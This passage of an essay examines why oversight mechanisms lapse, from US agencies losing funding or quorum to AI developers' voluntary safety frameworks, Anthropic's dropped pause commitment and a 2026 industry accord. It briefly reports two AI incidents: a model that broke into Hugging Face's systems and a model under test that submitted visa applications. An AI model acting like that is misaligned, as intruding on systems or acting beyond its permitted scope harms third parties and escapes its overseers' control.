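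| Body | Missing act | Who had to take it | Gap | Did the body return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Yearly appropriation | Congress and the president | Since autumn 1995 | No |
| Administrative Conference | Yearly appropriation, then a chairman | Congress and the president | October 1995 to March 2010 | Yes |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | First appointments after a redesign | The president and the Senate | January 2008 to August 2012 | Yes |
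| The same board | Replacing members the president removed | The president and the Senate | From January 2025 | Lawsuit undecided in mid-November 2026 |
| Federal Election Commission | Replacing members who left or whom the president removed | The president and the Senate | From spring 2025 | Senate vote due on December 7, 2026 |

### Two offices that lost their money

The Office of Technology Assessment advised members of Congress on science and technology. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, as the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) records. The office produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in that time, according to a review quoted by AIP. Its budget in its last year was $22 million.

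Congress could revive the office without passing a new law on what it does, just by funding it in the yearly bill that pays for Congress itself. R Street's *Congress needs to revive in-house tech office, think tank says* cites an estimate by Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman, that $2.5 million would be enough to start. The House included $6 million for the office in its fiscal 2020 spending bill, but the final version agreed with the Senate included nothing. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the negotiators instead gave the Government Accountability Office an extra $40 million, partly to hire more science staff.

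By then the Government Accountability Office had been doing some of the old office's work for years. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 technology assessments that it produced from 2002 to 2019, far fewer than the old office's 750, though that total includes many short papers. In 2019 it also opened a new science office and planned to expand the staff from 49 analysts to 140. This partial replacement weakened the case for bringing the old office back. When the National Academy of Public Administration studied how Congress gets scientific advice in 2019, it left revival out of its evaluation because of the substitute, according to the same Congressional Research Service report.

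The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how other agencies write rules and decide cases and recommends improvements, lost its funding in the same year. It had existed only on paper once before, because Congress created it in 1964 but gave it no money until 1968. The Congressional Research Service's *The Administrative Conference of the United States* (2010) credits it with nearly 200 recommendations over the next 28 years. Its work stopped on October 31, 1995, according to the *Administrative Conference of the United States Historical Supplement* (Pritzker, 2015).

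Congress never repealed the 1964 act, according to the ACUS website, but reopening the agency still took several further decisions. Congress renewed its authorization in 2004 and extended it in 2008, but provided no money either time. In March 2009 it appropriated $1.5 million (Madia, 2009, *Government Improvement Panel Finally Funded*) as part of a $410 billion spending law.

Even then ACUS had no chairman until the Senate confirmed Paul Verkuil on March 4, 2010. He began as the agency's only official and relied on former employees to help him set it up again. That year he testified to a House subcommittee that "restarting an agency is no instant proposition". Jensen, who worked on the revival as a congressional staffer, calculates in *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (2015) that the agency was out of existence for fifteen of its first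 fifty years.

Politics probably explains why only one of the two came back. The Administrative Conference had admirers in both parties, and nobody had taken over its work. Justices Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, who often disagreed on the Supreme Court, both testified in its favour in 2004. R Street reports that Republicans resisted reviving the technology office because they saw it as a liberal body with a Democratic agenda. Its critics remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space.

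### Money without a current authorization

Many federal programmes are in the opposite position, because their authorization has expired but Congress still pays for them. The Congressional Budget Office found that about $516 billion in fiscal 2024 appropriations went to activities whose authorizations had expired. The largest item, at about $119 billion, was medical care for veterans, whose authorization expired in 1998.

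Such programmes survive because an appropriation can serve as its own authorization. For a popular programme, Congress has to pass the spending law anyway, whereas a new authorization would need committee time and reopen old arguments about what the programme should do. Veterans' hospitals are a poor guide to how Congress would treat a small oversight office, though, because no member wants to be responsible for closing a hospital.

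The Administrative Conference is a closer comparison. From 2004 to early 2009 it had authorization but no money, and it did nothing. The authorization Congress passed in 2008 expired after fiscal 2011, but Congress kept funding the agency and it kept issuing recommendations. For this agency, at least, the yearly appropriation mattered much more than the authorization.

### The Federal Election Commission

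The Federal Election Commission enforces the rules on money in federal elections. It too has continued to operate although its funding was authorized only up to 1981. It stopped enforcing those rules in 2025 because it no longer had enough members.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement actions. In early 2025, two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, which left three members. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a third Republican left five months later to run for Congress. Both remaining members were Democrats.

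Weintraub's term had ended in 2007, but the law lets commissioners stay until a successor takes office, so she had served for almost 18 more years. This *holdover rule* makes continued service the default. It keeps seats filled if a president forgets to nominate anyone or the Senate is slow to confirm, but not if members resign or the president removes them.

Trump did not choose candidates for the empty seats until February 2026, about nine months after the commission lost its quorum, and the Senate took another ten months to vote on them. The country held midterm elections in the meantime. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* described them as part of what was projected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

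The commission's staff went on publishing campaign finance reports and flagging excessive contributions and missing data, so voters could still look up who had given money to a candidate. But nobody at the commission could open an investigation or impose a penalty, and more than 300 enforcement matters piled up. Roughly a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. After that, even a full commission could not seek penalties, so the people under investigation may escape punishment because of a vacancy that later ended.

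The staff shrank as well. According to Greenwood, the commission estimated in its annual financial report that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in fiscal 2026. New commissioners cannot quickly replace that knowledge, so the commission will probably work more slowly for some time after it regains a quorum.

On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee approved the two Republican nominees on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate planned to vote on December 7 on a batch of more than 100 nominees, including both. Supporters had until January, when Democrats would take control of the Senate. In a letter to the Senate majority leader, former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats could then block Trump's nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials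 Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

If the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have four members. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* explains that four commissioners must agree to open an investigation or penalize a violation. All four members, two Democrats and two Republicans, would therefore have to agree on each of these actions, and one resignation would end the quorum again.

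### The privacy board's two gaps

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, to see whether they respect people's rights. Congress created it after a recommendation by the commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks. The original board was part of the White House, and the president could dismiss its members at will.

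In 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency. It gave members fixed, staggered terms and deleted the language that had them serve at the president's pleasure. MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025) summarizes a court filing in which two later members stressed these changes. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed none of President George W. Bush's nominees to replace them before he left office. President Obama did not complete a slate of five nominees until December 2011. The Senate confirmed four of them in August 2012 and the chairman, the only full-time member, in May 2013.

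Congress's attempt to strengthen the board left it without members for four and a half years. Once it had members and staff, the board produced two long reports in 2014 on the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden had revealed. The redesign may well have justified the delay, but Congress could have avoided most of the gap by letting the old members stay until the new ones arrived.

The second gap began in January 2025. On January 21 a White House official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, and the White House dismissed them when they did not (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The chair was also leaving. That left one member, Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum.

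Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close a project, but its staff can continue work that members approved earlier, according to The Record. Hendrix reports in *Watching the Watchers* that Williams argued the board's work would go on, and pointed out that it had also been short of members in 2017 and 2018 and in 2021 and 2022. That argument is fair for the first months, but the staff gradually run out of approved projects, and they cannot start reviewing any surveillance programme that the government has begun since the board lost its quorum.

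LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing that the removals "hobble an agency that Congress created to assist it with oversight", according to the lawsuit as quoted by Just Security. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to reinstate them, which nominally gave the board a quorum. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order during the government's appeal. In October it postponed the argument until the Supreme Court had decided a related case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

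The appeal was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board's members. A victory would now help the board less than it would have in 2025, because Felten, whose term had already expired, lost his right to stay on as a holdover in January 2026. The court could still reinstate LeBlanc, whose term runs to January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum unless the Senate had confirmed someone else.

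### One person to break a quorum, two institutions to restore it

In the related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that Congress cannot bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and left several other questions open.

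The Court's reasoning depended on executive power. In the Court's view, an agency exercises that power when it carries out a law "against private parties". The Federal Trade Commission does this by issuing binding rules and suing companies. The privacy board only reviews government actions and gives advice, so its members have a better argument against removal than the trade commissioners had. The lower courts have not settled how broadly the decision applies. On November 17, a D.C. Circuit panel considered Trump's bid to remove members of two little-known boards (Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

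The same distinction would matter for an AI commission. Congress might still be able to protect its members from removal if its only powers were to test models with their developers' consent and publish the results. But if it could fine a developer or block a release, the president could probably remove them at will under *Slaughter*. Congress may therefore be unable to give an AI commission both power over companies and independence from the president.

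A president who can remove a commission's members can also stop it from acting by leaving it without a quorum. In July 2026, Trump removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). A president can do this alone in a day, but replacing the members takes a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, so a president who prefers an empty commission can keep it empty by not nominating anyone.

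The Senate can also use a quorum rule to stop a commission from acting. If a majority of senators dislike what the commission does, they can decline to confirm new members and wait until enough of the old ones leave that it loses its quorum. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the ways Congress could respond to *Slaughter*, and suggests that Congress could add quorum requirements to commissions that lack them. It warns that such rules could prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

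That drawback is especially serious for an oversight body. A quorum rule keeps one or two members from imposing fines or issuing rules on their own. But when a body mainly inspects and reports, its inaction usually benefits the organization it inspects. When the privacy board lacks a quorum, the surveillance agencies can continue as before with one fewer reviewer. An AI developer that would rather avoid testing would benefit in the same way if a testing commission lost its quorum.

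### Advisory bodies on AI

The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president on AI policy, has a firmer legal basis than most such panels. Congress created it in a January 2021 law, and it first met in May 2022. The law exempts it from the two-year expiry that applies to committees a president sets up, so no president has to renew it. But the commerce secretary chooses its members and could leave the committee empty by appointing nobody as terms ran out. The law would still be in force, and outsiders could tell that the committee had stopped working only from the dates of its last meeting and report.

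Britain had two comparable groups, neither with a founding law. The AI Council, a panel of outside experts, began advising ministers in 2019. In January 2021 it published a "roadmap" that called for a national AI strategy, and the government released one later that year. The members' terms ended in 2023, and ministers did not appoint successors.

The other group was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit founded in 2018 to advise on the responsible use of data and AI. Ministers closed the board in September 2023 but kept the unit's staff, and the following February they renamed the unit the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The staff could continue most of the practical work, but the government lost a group of outsiders who could disagree with it in public, which civil servants generally cannot do.

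In the same months, ministers were setting up what became the AI Security Institute, with far more money than either group had. The closures therefore look like part of a change in approach rather than neglect. Because the two British groups had no statute, nothing remained after they closed that could be mistaken for a working body.

### Neglect or choice?

Several of the American gaps also began with a deliberate decision rather than forgetfulness. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2010), a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference in 1995, along with hundreds of other small programmes, to save money. Trump chose which members of the privacy board to dismiss. A sceptic could argue that the default made no difference, because people in power did not want these bodies and would have got rid of them under any rule.

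The events of 1995 suggest that yearly funding made the technology office easier to close. That June, the House voted to keep a smaller version of it. The Senate wanted to close it, and the final spending law funded only its closure. Because the office needed new funding each year, it closed even though the two chambers had disagreed. If its funding had continued until Congress passed a law to stop it, opponents would have had to get a repeal through the House, which had just voted to keep the office.

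The default also affected how long the decision lasted. Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) won once, in 1995, and its supporters have had to start again with every spending bill since. The House voted to give it $6 million in 2019, but the Senate did not agree. Negotiators that year deliberately put the money into a different office, so some of the later refusals were choices too. But nobody in Congress has had to propose or defend a bill abolishing the OTA.

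The privacy board's first gap comes closest to plain neglect. Congress had just voted to make the board stronger, and neither Bush nor Obama announced that he wanted it empty. Both presidents and the Senate treated filling it as less urgent than other business. The Federal Election Commission's gap had mixed causes. Two commissioners resigned, Trump fired a third, and he and the Senate were then slow to replace them.

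A safeguard against neglect may not protect a new oversight body from a president who wants it to fail. A holdover rule, which lets members serve until their successors arrive, could have kept the old privacy board in place in 2008. It would not have helped LeBlanc, whom the White House dismissed with three years left in his term.

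## What holds a company to a voluntary safety commitment?

A company's safety policy usually has no end date, so it stays in force by default. Unlike some government bodies, it needs no yearly appropriation and has no members a president can remove. But the company can rewrite it without outside approval. Anthropic, for example, published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the eighth in May 2026.

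When one party alone decides whether to keep a mechanism, the default makes little difference to whether it survives, as the earlier calculation showed. How long a commitment lasts then depends on what the company would lose by dropping it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and rated developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost included them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but few people would dispute either point for the United States.

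A company can also leave a commitment's text unchanged but fail to carry it out. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to its share. Keeping the promise required OpenAI's managers to favour the team each time they divided up scarce computing power.

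### What it costs to back out

Bad publicity is the most obvious reason for a company to keep a voluntary safety commitment. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But people can only react to what they can see, so a company that openly weakens its policy is more likely to get bad headlines than one that keeps the text and quietly skips a test.

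Employees can see more, including which tests the company skipped, and the best researchers can easily find work at a competitor. But companies do not always listen to them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff can also use their power for purposes other than safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days.

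Investors have mixed motives. A disaster could destroy the value of their shares, but so could a long pause while competitors sell better models. Business customers can bind a developer more firmly by writing a safety promise into a contract. The developer then cannot change the promise without the customer's consent until the contract ends. But most customers care more about protecting their own data than about how the developer trains its next model.

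Consumer law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and since the 1990s it has treated a broken privacy policy as a form of deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its promises to keep users' information private. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

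An AI safety policy would be harder to enforce in this way. The commission would have to show that the policy misled customers about something that affected their choices, which is difficult if the company promised only to "consider" a measure. A company that publishes a weaker policy before acting on it can usually avoid the charge. The commission would also have to choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the White House's AI task force, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove commissioners at will.

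Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to the value of their shares. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. But a company does not commit fraud by making a sincere promise and later changing its mind. Lawyers therefore tend to advise companies to warn investors about risks rather than promise to avoid them. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

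People harmed by an AI system can sue whether or not the company broke a promise. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, brought under a California law against computer intrusion. In some lawsuits, a company's safety policy can serve as evidence of the precautions it thought necessary. That gives the company a reason to follow its policy, but also to keep it vague.

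### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in 2025, he took no action on the commitments.

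Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. One commitment, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, partly using an AI search tool. They scored the pair 1 if they found enough evidence and 0 if they did not.

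The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five met about half of the indicators on average.

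A company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have few weights to protect. A high score does not show that the promise changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway.

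The study is better evidence about the design of the commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. If a company did nothing, no report was due and no official had to ask why. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and suggest that companies publish a report after six months.

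### What the companies' own frameworks promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies on how they would identify and manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

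Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are much lower than those of Wang and colleagues because Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' written policies with the practice of older industries, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the companies' actions with their own promises. A young industry would probably do badly when compared with older ones. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by copying from each other's frameworks.

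Most of the frameworks leave serious steps, such as pausing development, to the company's discretion, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is unclear who has the final say. If nobody makes a decision, development continues. A framework that required a pause at a measurable threshold would instead put the burden of action on whoever wanted to continue.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific between versions, without a clear justification. Companies did not always publish a list of changes with reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The scores cover only what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

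The timing of a revision can also be informative. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by some employees with sophisticated access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been reasonable, since few companies could stop such an employee, but Anthropic made it just before it would have had to meet the old standard. OpenAI also narrowed its framework in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through other policies.

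Frequent revision has an advantage too, because a company can update an outdated threshold without the votes that a statute would need. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes are easy to make, which protects a company's policy from becoming outdated but also lets the company loosen it whenever it likes.

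### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy contained one of the industry's firmest commitments. It defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

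On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. According to Firstpost, the company said it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause". Time, which reviewed the new text, reported a narrower promise to "delay" development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", and its promises about competitors are in an appendix.

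Under the old policy, anyone at the company who wanted to continue training before the safeguards were ready had to get the policy changed first. The revision shifted the burden of action to anyone who wants to stop, who must now persuade the leadership that both conditions hold. A company that trails a competitor, or is unsure whether it does, therefore continues training by default.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, but none had formed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred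 a flexible response to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus's crew had orders not to release him from the mast, but nobody outside Anthropic had the power to hold the company to its old policy.

A pause by one developer could lower or raise the overall risk, depending on how it affects the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four leading developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. The chance that at least one of them does is 3.9% a year. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 3.0%. The pause would do more harm than good only if it raised each remaining developer's risk from 1% to more than about 1.33%. That could happen if the developer that paused had been setting an example, or had been winning support for regulation that it could no longer influence. Nobody has measured whether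 one company has that much effect on its rivals.

The example assumes the same risk for all four developers because the promise to pause applied only when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. If Anthropic could continue development at a much lower risk than its rivals, a pause would achieve less and the argument for continuing would be stronger.

Critics also worried that the change damaged trust in such promises. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI developers worthless. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is mainly useful when competitors do not pause. In Anthropic's defence, it openly announced and explained the change, and its announcement called the policy a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic,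 2026). But the publicity did not stop the company from making the change, even though safety was central to its reputation.

Version 3.0 also added duties that did not depend on a pause. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on October 6, almost three months before its target date. The company keeps an archive of goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified", so outsiders can see when it changes a goal, but they still depend on Anthropic to judge whether it has met one.

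Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists the company's voluntary actions alongside principles for legislation. The pause shows that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. However, it covers general release rather than training, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

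### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Other leading developers had tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct before Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic had also done this to a lesser extent in a footnote to its earlier policy.

| Framework | Condition | What the company may or will do | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards for that type of risk | It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival |
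| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt some protections itself | No fixed minimum relative to rivals |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic leads the race and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe | It will delay development | Its own leaders judge both conditions |

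OpenAI's clause has the clearest limits. The company has to confirm that the rival's release has happened and say publicly that it is lowering its safeguards, so it cannot use the clause in secret without breaking its own policy. Google DeepMind reasons that some protections benefit society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and treats those as recommendations for the whole industry.

This reasoning is sound for some risks. If one company already sells a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker can use that model, and stricter safeguards at other companies will prevent little harm. The reasoning is much weaker when the risk is a developer losing control of its own model, because a competitor's carelessness does not make that model any safer.

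Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead all companies to lower their standards together. If every developer promised only to stay slightly ahead of the least careful one, the least careful would in effect set the standard for everyone. Conditional promises can also raise standards, if each company agrees in advance to adopt a strict safeguard once the others do. But someone has to organize such an agreement and check that the companies keep it.

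### The accord of September 2026

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, was partly an attempt to hold companies to voluntary safety commitments. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

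Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps in the two-page text. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
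3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already took several of these steps in some form or had promised them before. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord morally binding. He also told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner and colleagues.

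Competitors are poorly placed to hold a company to a voluntary safety commitment. They cannot inspect one another's training runs, and a company that accuses a rival of carelessness invites scrutiny of its own practices. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

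The administration has since begun to build some monitoring. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The incident prompted the task force's first action, a warning to AI companies that its leaders would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents.

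The task force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a working group on the accord under Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

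The accord set no dates, so the companies could put off each step indefinitely without openly breaking their word. The White House published dates after a meeting with the task force on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee.

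These dates fix part of what Wang and colleagues criticized in the 2023 commitments. If a company has no auditor on January 1, journalists and officials can ask why, and the company's silence will no longer look like compliance. But the dates mostly cover the start of the work. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They also report to the company's own board rather than to the public. A company could meet every deadline while giving its auditor little access.

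The companies may keep to the timetable because they fear the government's other powers, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models in June. That fear makes the accord harder to ignore than its wording alone would, but only while the White House remains interested. The board committees are due to meet less than two weeks before the task force's 120 days run out. After the deadline, someone in the administration would have to decide to keep asking what the auditors found.

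### Putting a commitment in the company's charter

A company can make a commitment harder to drop by writing it into its *corporate charter*, the legal document that establishes the company and sets out who controls it. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, changing a charter generally requires approval from the board and then from the shareholders. The board or the chief executive can usually change a safety policy without a shareholder vote.

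Anthropic's charter gives special voting rights to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its investors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They could elect some of the directors, and the number they could elect was to grow over time to a majority of the board. Investors who disliked a cautious decision therefore could not simply vote out the directors who made it.

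Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no end date, but under the 2023 arrangements, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not published how large that supermajority had to be. The trust is also weaker if a few people who agree with one another hold most of the shares, since they can form a supermajority much more easily than many investors with different interests.

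OpenAI's experience suggests that a legal structure can resist change better than a policy can. A nonprofit controlled the company, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October. The company got much of what it wanted, including a simpler structure for investors. But the process took most of a year and the attorneys general imposed conditions, whereas Anthropic needed no outside consent to drop its promise to pause.

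The trust also needs people to keep it working. Two of Anthropic's first five trustees had left by the spring of 2024, and no new trustee joined until June 2025. The charter stayed in force throughout, much as the privacy board's statute did while the board's seats were empty.

Even a full set of trustees can only choose who sits on the board. Under Anthropic's earlier safety policies, the board had to consult the trust before approving a change, but did not need its agreement. The trust was in place in February 2026 when the company gave up the promise to pause. Anthropic could have written that promise into its charter, where dropping it would have required a shareholder vote. But correcting the capability thresholds that triggered a pause would then have required the same vote, and Anthropic has revised some of those thresholds since February.

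## Does writing a safety duty into statute make it last?

Since January 1, 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can drop a voluntary policy by itself, but to end this duty it must persuade both houses of the legislature and the governor to change the law, which puts the burden of action on whoever wants less oversight.

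In the earlier calculation, a repeal that needed four independent consents almost never passed. But lawmakers can weaken a law without repealing it outright. In 2026 they softened or delayed three of the first major AI laws. New York rewrote its law before it took effect, Colorado replaced its own, and the European Union postponed a central part of the AI Act.

| Way to weaken a law | Who has to act | What happens if nobody acts |
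|---|---|---|
| Postpone its start date | The legislature that passed it | The duties begin on time |
| Amend it | The legislature that passed it | The text stays as it is |
| Override it with a law from a higher level of government (*pre-emption*) | Congress and the president, for a US state law | The state law stays in force |
| Challenge it in court | Someone who sues, and a judge | Officials can enforce it |
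| Leave it unenforced | Nobody | Violations go unpunished |

A delay needs the same votes as a repeal, but it is easier to agree on. Supporters can vote for a delay without giving up the law, and opponents gain time to seek further changes. Non-enforcement needs no votes, so it is the only one of the three methods where inaction favours the law's opponents.

### California and New York

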